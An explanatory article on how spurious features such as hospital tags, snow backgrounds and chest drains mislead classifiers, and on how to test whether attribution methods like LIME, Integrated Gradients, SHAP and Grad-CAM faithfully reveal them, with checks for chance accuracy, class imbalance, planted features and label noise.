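# Spurious correlations and the validity of explanation methods for classifiers

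## Classifiers, attribution methods and spurious features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers. Reading those numbers reveals little about why a network classified a given X-ray as pneumonia, so researchers have built explanation methods. The most common kind, the attribution method, scores each input feature by its importance to the classifier's output. The scores for one input form an attribution map. For an image, the map usually appears as a heatmap over the picture and is also called a saliency map.

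Attribution maps are useful partly because classifiers often get the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose most of the pneumonia X-rays in a collection came from one hospital, which puts its own tag in the corner of every image. The tag is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the collected data but has no meaningful connection to the task. If a classifier relied on the tag, a correct attribution map would give the tag high scores and a radiologist could easily spot the problem, but it is much harder to check whether the map is correct.

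### From an input to a class score

To a classifier, a colour photograph is a list of numbers, three per pixel. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, write the classifier as a function $m$ that takes such a list $x$ and returns one number per class. These raw class scores are the logits. A further step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

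$$p_c = \frac{e^{m(x)_c}}{\sum_k e^{m(x)_k}}$$

If a classifier gives a photograph a logit of 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "husky", the softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. An attribution method can target either the logit or the probability, and the choice can change the map, because the probability of "wolf" also rises when the logit for "husky" falls. Gevaert and colleagues use the logits.

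The numbers pass through a series of layers in the network. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs labelled examples through the network, computes a loss that is large when the network assigned the recorded label a low probability, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

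Nothing in this procedure refers to what the label means, so the network uses whatever lowers the loss. The recorded labels may also differ from the true class, either at random or in a pattern, which is called label noise. A tired annotator who labels one husky "wolf" adds random noise, while an annotator who believes that every grey dog is a wolf adds a pattern that a network can learn.

### Test data from the same source

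Developers normally train a classifier on part of the labelled data and report its accuracy on the rest. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a spurious feature. A classifier that reads the tag scores well on both parts because the tag marks pneumonia in both.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in an old collection of newsgroup messages. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but on only 57.3% of a new set of web pages, 819 on each topic, where chance accuracy is 50%. The classifier had been using words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. After the researchers removed many such words by hand and retrained the classifier,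 its accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing between the two versions by held-out accuracy would have selected the one that did worse on the web pages.

Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in more than their headers, and even the cleaned classifier lost about 20 points of accuracy on the web pages, so the headers do not account for the whole drop. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which only the frequency of ten planted artificial features changed between validation and test. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other. In the final test data, it appeared in 10% of both. They then found pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose final test accuracy differed by at least 5%.

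The classic case of the same mistake is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, concluded that no tricks were involved, and his owner was indeed not cheating. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He was watching people's posture, which tensed as his taps approached the correct number and relaxed when he reached it. Pfungst discovered this by testing Hans in conditions where posture could not guide him to the answer. More questions from a visible questioner who knew the answers would not have revealed it.

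### Features that matter to the task and features that matter to the classifier

The opposite of a spurious feature is a core feature, which is part of what the class means, such as the animal in an animal photograph. Both terms describe the data and the task, while reliance describes the classifier. A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. For example, if the snow behind a wolf is repainted as grass, the wolf is left untouched, and the "wolf" score drops, the classifier relies on the snow. A data set can contain many photographs of wolves in front of snow without the classifier relying on the snow. Gevaert and colleagues draw the same distinction between how informative a feature is in the data and how important it is to a particular model. They note that a model may use only some of the informative features, or even use uninformative ones.

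A suppressor is a feature unrelated to the class that a classifier uses to remove noise from another feature. Similarly, when someone weighs flour in a bowl, the bowl's weight carries no information about the amount of flour, but they have to subtract it from the total to get the flour's weight. A classifier can rely heavily on a suppressor for good reasons, but a viewer who sees the feature highlighted may well take this for a mistake.

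### What the attribution methods compute

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to make saliency maps for a chosen class. If $f(x)$ is the score of that class, the attribution of feature $i$ is $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly. Many implementations take the absolute value of this gradient.

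The gradient is a misleading measure of a feature's importance where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets an importance of zero, even though setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

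Gradient maps of images also tend to look like static. The remedy in *SmoothGrad* (2017) is to make $n$ copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average the gradient maps:

$$\hat{g}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the cleaner result to the noise averaging out while the main signal stays. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state more precisely that as the number of copies grows, the average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes this blurred classifier, and the noise level $\sigma$ determines how close it is to the original. If the software averages absolute values, as some versions do, the result is not the gradient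 of any blurred classifier.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by looking at more than one point. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

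The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and users can check the approximation by comparing the total of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$.

Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, both features equal $\alpha$ at each point on the line from the baseline to the input. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is $\alpha$, so $\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$, and by symmetry $\mathrm{IG}_2 = \tfrac12$. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the first feature does not change, so its score is 0. The gradient for $x_2$ is 1 all along the line, so its score is 1. The scores differ even though the model and the input are the same. Neither result is an error, but an attribution map is hard to interpret without knowing its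 baseline.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, never looks inside the classifier. For an image it does the following:

1. Cut the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels in grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are present, with more weight on copies close to the original.

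If $z'$ records which superpixels are present in a copy $z$, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness, LIME picks the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

subject to a limit on how many may be nonzero. The coefficients are the attributions. The patches limit what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain it.

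Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$, among $d$ features forming the set $N$, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

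The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the classifier's output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Computing it exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so software estimates it by sampling. A classifier cannot run on part of an input, so the method must also fill in the absent features, and different ways of filling them in give different Shapley values.

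SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions even for a simple function with a shared baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from baseline to input. The feature switched second produces the entire change in either order, so each feature gets $\tfrac12$. They call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

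Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the class score and hands it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ below it in proportion to what each contributed, its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer. Researchers used it to find that an image classifier was recognising horses by a watermark on the photographs. However, Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give identical outputs for every input but receive different LRP scores. Sarpong and Commey also note that under some variants of the LRP rule, a feature with no effect on the output can get a nonzero score.

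*Grad-CAM* (2016) works on convolutional networks, whose layers keep a rough spatial layout of the image. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

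where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Software then stretches the result to the size of the photograph, so the map is a soft blob that covers a region and cannot settle questions about fine detail.

Two other kinds of explanation evaluate concepts or training examples instead of input features. Concept-based explanation measures how much a concept a person has named, such as "stripes", affects the score for a class. Training-example ranking orders the training examples by how much each contributed to a given prediction.

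### The wolf and the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in what became a stock example of a spurious feature. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

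The subjects were 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. After seeing these, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed patches of snow for the misclassified husky. After that, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

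The students saw the same photographs again, which may have helped some of them regardless of the explanations. The more important limit is that LIME was right in this case, which the researchers knew because they had built the flaw themselves. The experiment shows that people can use a correct explanation, but it doesn't measure how often a wrong one would mislead them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

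An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the classifier actually does, and plausible if it agrees with what a person expects to see. For the snow classifier, the faithful map is implausible because it highlights the snow rather than the husky. If LIME had highlighted the husky's ears and muzzle instead, most viewers would have found the map reassuring, but it would have been false.

People often confuse plausible explanations with faithful ones, including people who evaluate attribution methods. A common test draws a box around the object and measures how much of the attribution falls inside. Sarpong and Commey object that a method can score perfectly on this test while the model relies on something outside the box. Much of the early case for SmoothGrad has the same weakness. *SmoothGrad* reports better "visual coherence", and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* praises maps "more aligned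 with human expectations". The smoother maps may also be more faithful, but their appearance cannot establish that.

Researchers can measure an explanation's faithfulness when they already know which features the classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, then checked how many of those words LIME found. It recovered over 90%. This is evidence that LIME is faithful, but for classifiers simple enough to understand without it. Deep image networks don't come with a list of the features they use, against which an explanation could be checked.

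An odd-looking attribution map may reflect a fault in the attribution method or in the network, among other causes. Sundararajan and colleagues found a fault of the second kind in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Integrated Gradients gave several atoms identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. The map was right, because a flaw in the network's design made it treat those atoms identically.

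The other cause is the method, and Integrated Gradients can also be an example of this. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero for every black pixel, so the map would give a panda's black patches zero attribution even if the classifier recognised pandas by them.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the method, or either from artefacts of altering the data. They therefore turned to axioms, which are properties, such as completeness, that a method must have by construction. Axioms exclude some faults, but as Gevaert and colleagues observe, methods that satisfy them can still be inaccurate, and several methods can satisfy the same axioms and disagree about the same prediction. If a method gives all the high scores in a wolf photograph to the snow, the user still has to work out whether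 the classifier relies on the snow or the method has misplaced the scores.

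## Checking that the classifier has learned class-specific information

The box test can't settle this. Whether a map puts its highest scores inside the box around the animal depends on two unknowns: whether the classifier relies on the animal, and whether the method correctly reports what the classifier relies on. This allows four outcomes:

| | Map highlights the animal | Map does not highlight the animal |
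|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the animal | Map is right and passes | Map is wrong and fails |
| Classifier does not rely on the animal | Map is wrong and passes | Map is right and fails |

If the classifier relies on the animal, the box test works. If it doesn't, the test rewards wrong maps and penalises right ones.

A little algebra shows how bad this can get. Let $r$ be the share of photographs on which the classifier relies on the animal, and $q$ the share of maps that are right about the animal. Suppose for simplicity that the method is equally reliable whether or not the classifier uses the animal. The share of maps that pass is then

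$$s = rq + (1-r)(1-q)$$

The pass rate is $0.63+0.03=0.66$ when $r=0.7$ and $q=0.9$, and $0.03+0.63=0.66$ when $r=0.3$ and $q=0.1$. A tester who gets 66% therefore can't tell a good method applied to a mostly sound classifier from a terrible method applied to a mostly unsound one. At $r=0.5$ every method passes half the time, and when $r$ is lower, better methods get lower scores. The pass rate measures the quality of the method only when $r$ is close to 1, and the tester has to establish that $r$ is close to 1 without using the maps.

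*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) makes the same point about text, arguing that an explanation of a model can be correct even when the model is wrong, so "the correct explanation cannot be independent of the model".

A saliency map can look sensible even when the classifier is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether Grad-CAM maps could separate a convolutional network's correct disease reports from its false alarms. They used X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Whenever the network reported a disease, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. They evaluated this measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen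 correct report scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The concentration measure got 0.484 at the NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better at all three, with 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Much of the concentration measure's better result in Hanoi came from differences in which diseases the network reported there and how often it was wrong about each.

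These figures show that a reader cannot infer from a plausible map that the classifier is sound. They don't show that Grad-CAM was unfaithful, because a network that misreads healthy lung tissue as pneumonia should get a map that highlights lung tissue.

### Three classifiers with nothing to find on the animal

A classifier that is right on half of a balanced set of wolf and husky photographs has no class-specific information, meaning information that distinguishes one class from the other on new data. Its output still depends on the pixels, because even a network with random weights reacts to brightness and edges, and repainting the animal would probably change its scores a little. A faithful map might therefore highlight the animal or the sky, and the tester has no grounds for expecting either.

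A classifier that has memorised its training set can be right on every training photograph and at chance on new ones. It may recognise one wolf picture by a twig and another by a scratch on the lens. Anyone who tested an attribution method on the training photographs would see perfect accuracy and expect the maps to highlight muzzles and ears, but faithful maps would highlight the twig and the scratch.

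The classifier that learned snow is the most misleading of the three, because its accuracy is also high on new photographs from the same collection. With this classifier, a faithful explanation method fails the box test on every photograph. A program that ignored the classifier and always highlighted the largest object would pass, and would rank first in a comparison of methods.

### When the function is already known

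None of this means that a classifier must be accurate before anyone can test an explanation of it. Take the linear function

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0\,x_3$$

at the input $(2,1,5)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6, setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 2, and setting $x_3$ to zero does nothing. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives scores of 6, −2 and 0, while the plain gradient gives 3, −2 and 0. The two methods answer different questions, and both are right about $x_3$. A method that gave $x_3$ a high score would be wrong about this function even if someone had picked the weights by rolling dice and the function classified at chance.

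Deep networks are too complicated to read off in this way, but a tester can still compare a map with the network's responses. Gevaert and colleagues describe a test called Deletion, which masks the pixels that the map ranks highest and records how fast the class score falls. Deletion doesn't use the labels, so it can in principle be run on a classifier that has learned nothing. However, a photograph full of masked pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to it arbitrarily. For this reason, Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels.

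When the expected answer comes from the data, such as a box around the animal or a radiologist's outline of a tumour, the tester needs to check the classifier before comparing maps with that answer. Four checks are useful, and it is best to do them in order because the early ones take little work and the later ones are hard to interpret if the early ones fail.

### Held-out accuracy and chance

The first check is whether the classifier does better than guessing on images it did not train on. On a balanced two-class test, a guesser is right on each image with probability ½, so the probability that it gets at least $k$ of $n$ images right is

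$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

The p-value is the probability that random guessing would score at least as well as the classifier. For 58 correct out of 100, it is about 0.067, or roughly one in fifteen. For 580 out of 1,000, it is below 0.000001. The accuracy is 58% in both cases, but only the larger test gives strong evidence that the classifier has learned anything.

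The calculation is not valid for a classifier chosen from several because it had the best test score. If 20 classifiers guess independently, the probability that at least one gets 58 or more out of 100 right is about 75%, so the chosen classifier needs to be tested again on new data.

Above-chance accuracy is also not enough to make a classifier suitable for testing explanations. Suppose a classifier recognises a share $k$ of the photographs and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/2$, so an accuracy of 58% means that $k$ is 0.16. For the 84% of photographs on which it guesses, there is no reason to expect a faithful map to highlight the animal. A tester who finds that most maps miss the animal therefore learns very little about the explanation method.

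The held-out images also have to be independent of the training images. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a classifier for 15 eye diseases. Its developers first split their data by image, which let photographs of the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set. When they split by patient instead, the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. The new split also changed the mix of cases, so memorising patients may not explain the whole drop. In a clinical evaluation of 68 cases, the classifier was right 64.7% of the time.

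### Unequal classes

Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than another. If 90% of the photographs show huskies and 10% show wolves, a program that labels every photograph "husky" has an accuracy of 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each class. The program is correct on 100% of the huskies and 0% of the wolves, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the level expected by chance with two classes.

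Medical datasets are often far more imbalanced than this. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set from a Spanish hospital in which 82 of 21,770 X-rays showed a collapsed lung. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right 99.6% of the time.

A classifier with a balanced accuracy near 50% may still have learned class-specific information, because its cut-off may be in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues set their network's cut-offs on NIH data and kept them for the other hospitals. At Stanford, the network then detected edema, or fluid in the lungs, in only 1 of the 121 patient images that showed it (0.8%). Its balanced accuracy for edema was therefore at most 50.4%, even if it raised no false alarms. Yet the AUROC for edema, which does not depend on a cut-off, was above 0.82. The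 network could rank the images quite well by how likely they were to show edema, so there was something for an attribution method to explain. It makes sense to calculate both balanced accuracy and AUROC before rejecting a classifier.

### Data in which the association is broken

The snow classifier passes both of these checks. To catch it, the tester needs photographs in which snow doesn't predict the label. The simplest way to get them is to sort the test photographs into four groups: wolves on snow, wolves on grass, huskies on snow and huskies on grass. A classifier that relies only on snow gets every wolf on snow and husky on grass right and all the others wrong, so its overall accuracy is 50% if the groups are of equal size. A classifier that relies only on the animal does equally well in all four groups. Most real classifiers will be somewhere in between.

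Sometimes two of the four groups are empty. This happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained such networks on the same kind of data. The positive images came from a public repository of 408 X-rays that its maintainers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. Because the NIH images included no positives and the repository images no negatives, every systematic difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. A network could therefore separate the classes by recognising the source of each image, without using any information from the lungs.

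The networks performed very well on held-out X-rays from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish data, which they expected to contain fewer spurious features because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out images from their own data set and badly on the other data set.

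A drop in performance at a new hospital can have causes other than spurious correlations, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The label "positive" might also have had different meanings in the two sources. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, whereas a Spanish patient counted as positive after a positive laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal. But the gap remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

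The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team had by then audited hundreds of models and found that the architecture made little difference, while changing the data made a lot. Later work found spurious features that are harder to spot than a letter in the corner. Zhang, Griner and colleagues showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) that the contrast and sharpness of the whole image, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can also reveal the image's source.

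Passing a test at a new hospital is weaker evidence that a network has learned class-specific information than failing is evidence that it hasn't, because some spurious features predict the class at both the old and new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals that were not in their training data. If sicker patients are more often X-rayed lying in bed, for example, and hospitals use a different beam direction for them, a network can use beam direction to predict illness at any of these hospitals. The patients' position in the image also differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of DeGrave and colleagues' data sets. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, even though half of that performance remained at a new hospital.

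The more recent results of Chapagai and colleagues look much better. Their convolutional network averaged an AUROC of 0.857 at the NIH and 0.824 at Stanford on the eight findings labeled at both. In Hanoi, the average rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings. One likely reason for the difference from the COVID-19 networks is that the images with and without each disease came from the same hospital. The improvement in Hanoi probably has more to do with the labels, since five radiologists agreed on each label there, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. A score at a new hospital therefore depends on the quality of the labels as well as on what the network learned, and better labels could hide a drop in performance caused by a spurious feature.

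Even testing on external data, which is an imperfect check, is rare in some fields. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 18.8% of the studies it covered had done so.

Sorting images by the suspected feature gives a more direct answer if the sorting is done carefully. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so a classifier that relies on drains will find patients who have already been diagnosed. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Pedersen and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to the output of MedCLIP, a network that other researchers had trained on X-rays and medical reports. Its AUROC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without.

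The small gap in the newer experiment is weak evidence of progress. The group with drains contained 1,692 images of collapsed lungs and 10,494 images without one. If every image in a group has a drain, the drain can't help to tell them apart, so even a classifier that relied heavily on drains might show no gap. Comparing collapsed lungs without a drain against X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung would be more informative, since a classifier that relied on drains would rate the second group as more likely to have a collapsed lung. The drain labels are also questionable. A network produced those for the images without a collapsed lung, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images themselves, three had a visible drain despite the label "no drain".

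### Inserting the suspected feature

The fourth check is to add the suspected feature to images that lack it, keep everything else the same, and count how many predictions change. This directly tests whether the classifier relies on the feature, whereas the third check gives only indirect evidence from the classifier's errors.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the count into a number called the spurious score. They wanted classifiers with flaws they knew about, so they planted the flaws. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. In the training data, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images from the pre-puberty class. In other versions they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. If $c$ is the added feature, $j$ is the class it marks, and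 $\hat y$ is the classifier's prediction, the spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat y(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $x$ is an image without the feature. To estimate it, the tester collects untagged X-rays that the classifier does not call pre-puberty, pastes the tag onto each, and calculates the share that the classifier now does call pre-puberty.

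Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85 for one of the planted features. For example, if 178 of 200 predictions switch to pre-puberty, the score is 0.89. They call a model normal if its score is below 0.1 for all three features and every class, which for the hand X-rays means fifteen scores. If 12 of 200 predictions switch, the score is 0.06, which is below that limit. A model whose highest score is 0.4 is neither spurious nor normal. Leaving such models out is sensible in an experiment that needs clear cases, but someone checking a real classifier will have to deal with them.

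Two hundred images are barely enough for these thresholds. The 95% confidence interval for 178 out of 200 runs from about 0.84 to 0.93, and for 12 out of 200 from about 0.03 to 0.10, so each interval reaches its threshold. A thousand images would be better, if they are available.

A high spurious score shows that the model relies on the tag. If that model assigns a tagged X-ray to pre-puberty, the map should mark the tag as important, and a map that doesn't is wrong. The normal model is just as useful for testing because it ignores the tag, so a map should not mark the tag as important. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods often did.

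A low score is less conclusive than a high one. The score counts only predictions that switch, so if the tag raises the probability of pre-puberty from 0.1 to 0.4 and another class remains more probable, the score does not change. The classifier still relies on the tag under the definition of reliance used here. Measuring the change in the classifier's output probabilities avoids this problem. The score also covers only the features that someone thought to add.

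Pasting a patch onto an image also covers whatever was underneath and adds sharp edges, and either could change a prediction. A tester can control for this by pasting other patches of the same size. DeGrave and colleagues did so when testing the letters that radiographers put on X-rays to mark left and right, which looked different in their two sources of images. They swapped the letters between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 on the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million on the negative one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, none lowered the odds on the positive image as much, and only 4 raised the odds on the negative image as much. The letters clearly mattered to the network on these two images, but one pair can't show how often they decided the diagnosis.

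Newer image generators can insert things that nobody could paste in by hand. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray. Radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. The researchers ran several existing classifiers on X-rays before and after editing, and adding one disease changed the scores for all the others they tested. For example, adding a lung mass raised one recent model's scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifiers treat one disease as a sign of another.

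That is probably partly right, but the edits sometimes changed more than one thing. When the researchers asked the tool to add edema, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images, compared with 35 to 50% for the other diseases. A classifier that raises its score for an enlarged heart on such an image may be correct. A higher score for a hernia after the tool has added edema is harder to justify, because the radiologists found that most of the edited images showed no unrequested disease that was medically unrelated to the requested one.

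## Allowing for label noise

Most of these checks compare a classifier's predictions with the recorded labels, which can often be wrong. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) examined part of CIFAR-10N, a version of a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with labels from human annotators. About 40% of the labels in that part were wrong. Wrong labels in the test data make the measured accuracy misleading without changing the classifier, but wrong labels in the training data can change the classifier and therefore any faithful attribution map of it.

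### Random errors

Suppose a classifier with two classes has a true accuracy of $a$, and annotators gave each test image the wrong label with probability $e$. A prediction matches the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong. If the annotators' errors are independent of the classifier's, the measured accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With a true accuracy of 0.95 and a flip rate of 0.1, this gives $0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86$. A tester who knows the flip rate can work backwards, as long as it is below one half:

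$$a = \frac{a'-e}{1-2e}$$

Here $(0.86-0.1)/0.8$ returns the original 0.95. Even a perfect classifier would score only 0.90 on these labels.

The formula is equivalent to $a' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(a-\tfrac12)$, so random errors in the test labels shrink the classifier's margin over chance. A guesser still scores 50%, but a useful classifier becomes harder to tell from a guesser. The tester therefore needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many test images, which is about 1.6 times as many for a flip rate of 10% and 4 times as many for a flip rate of 25%.

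The independence assumption is the weak point, because blurred photographs are hard for both annotators and classifiers to label correctly. In the example, the classifier is wrong on 5% of the images and the labels are wrong on 10%. If all of the classifier's errors fell on wrongly labelled images, the measured accuracy would be 0.95. If none did, it would be 0.85. In the first case, the inverted formula gives a true accuracy of 1.06, which is impossible, so the tester can at least infer that the assumption or the flip rate is wrong.

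Random errors in the training labels often do less harm than the measured accuracy suggests. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated tables of 1,000 examples with two features. In half of the tables, the class depended only on the first feature. They flipped 0, 25 or 50% of the labels and trained small decision trees, which classify by applying a short series of yes-or-no tests to the features. Trees this small are easy to read, so there is little doubt about which features they use.

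With clean labels, the trees were always right and used only the first feature. With 25% of the labels flipped, measured accuracy fell to between 0.69 and 0.72, but the first feature still had at least 97% of the importance in every tree. The formula gives 0.75 for a tree that has learned the rule perfectly, so most of the drop came from errors in the labels used for scoring. With 50% flipped, the labels contained no information about either feature, and the first feature's share of the importance ranged from 0 to 69%, depending on which accidental pattern the tree had learned.

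### Errors that follow a pattern

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 dog photographs and 1,000 cat photographs, 200 of each show the animal on a sofa. An annotator who associates sofas with cats labels half of the dogs on sofas as cats and labels every other photograph correctly.

| | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat | Share recorded as cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a sofa | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| Elsewhere | 800 | 800 | 50% |

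Wrong labels on only 5% of the photographs created an association between sofas and the label "cat" that the photographs themselves don't contain, so the sofa is now a spurious feature.

A network might use the sofa even if it recognised every animal perfectly. It is trained to predict the recorded label, which is "cat" for half of the dogs on sofas. It therefore gets the lowest loss by assigning a cat probability of 0.5 to dogs on sofas and 0 to other dogs. A map that explained the "cat" score of a dog on a sofa by highlighting the sofa would be faithful to this network. But a user would be wrong to conclude from the map that sofas help to identify real cats, because the network uses the sofa to predict whether a dog has been labelled "cat".

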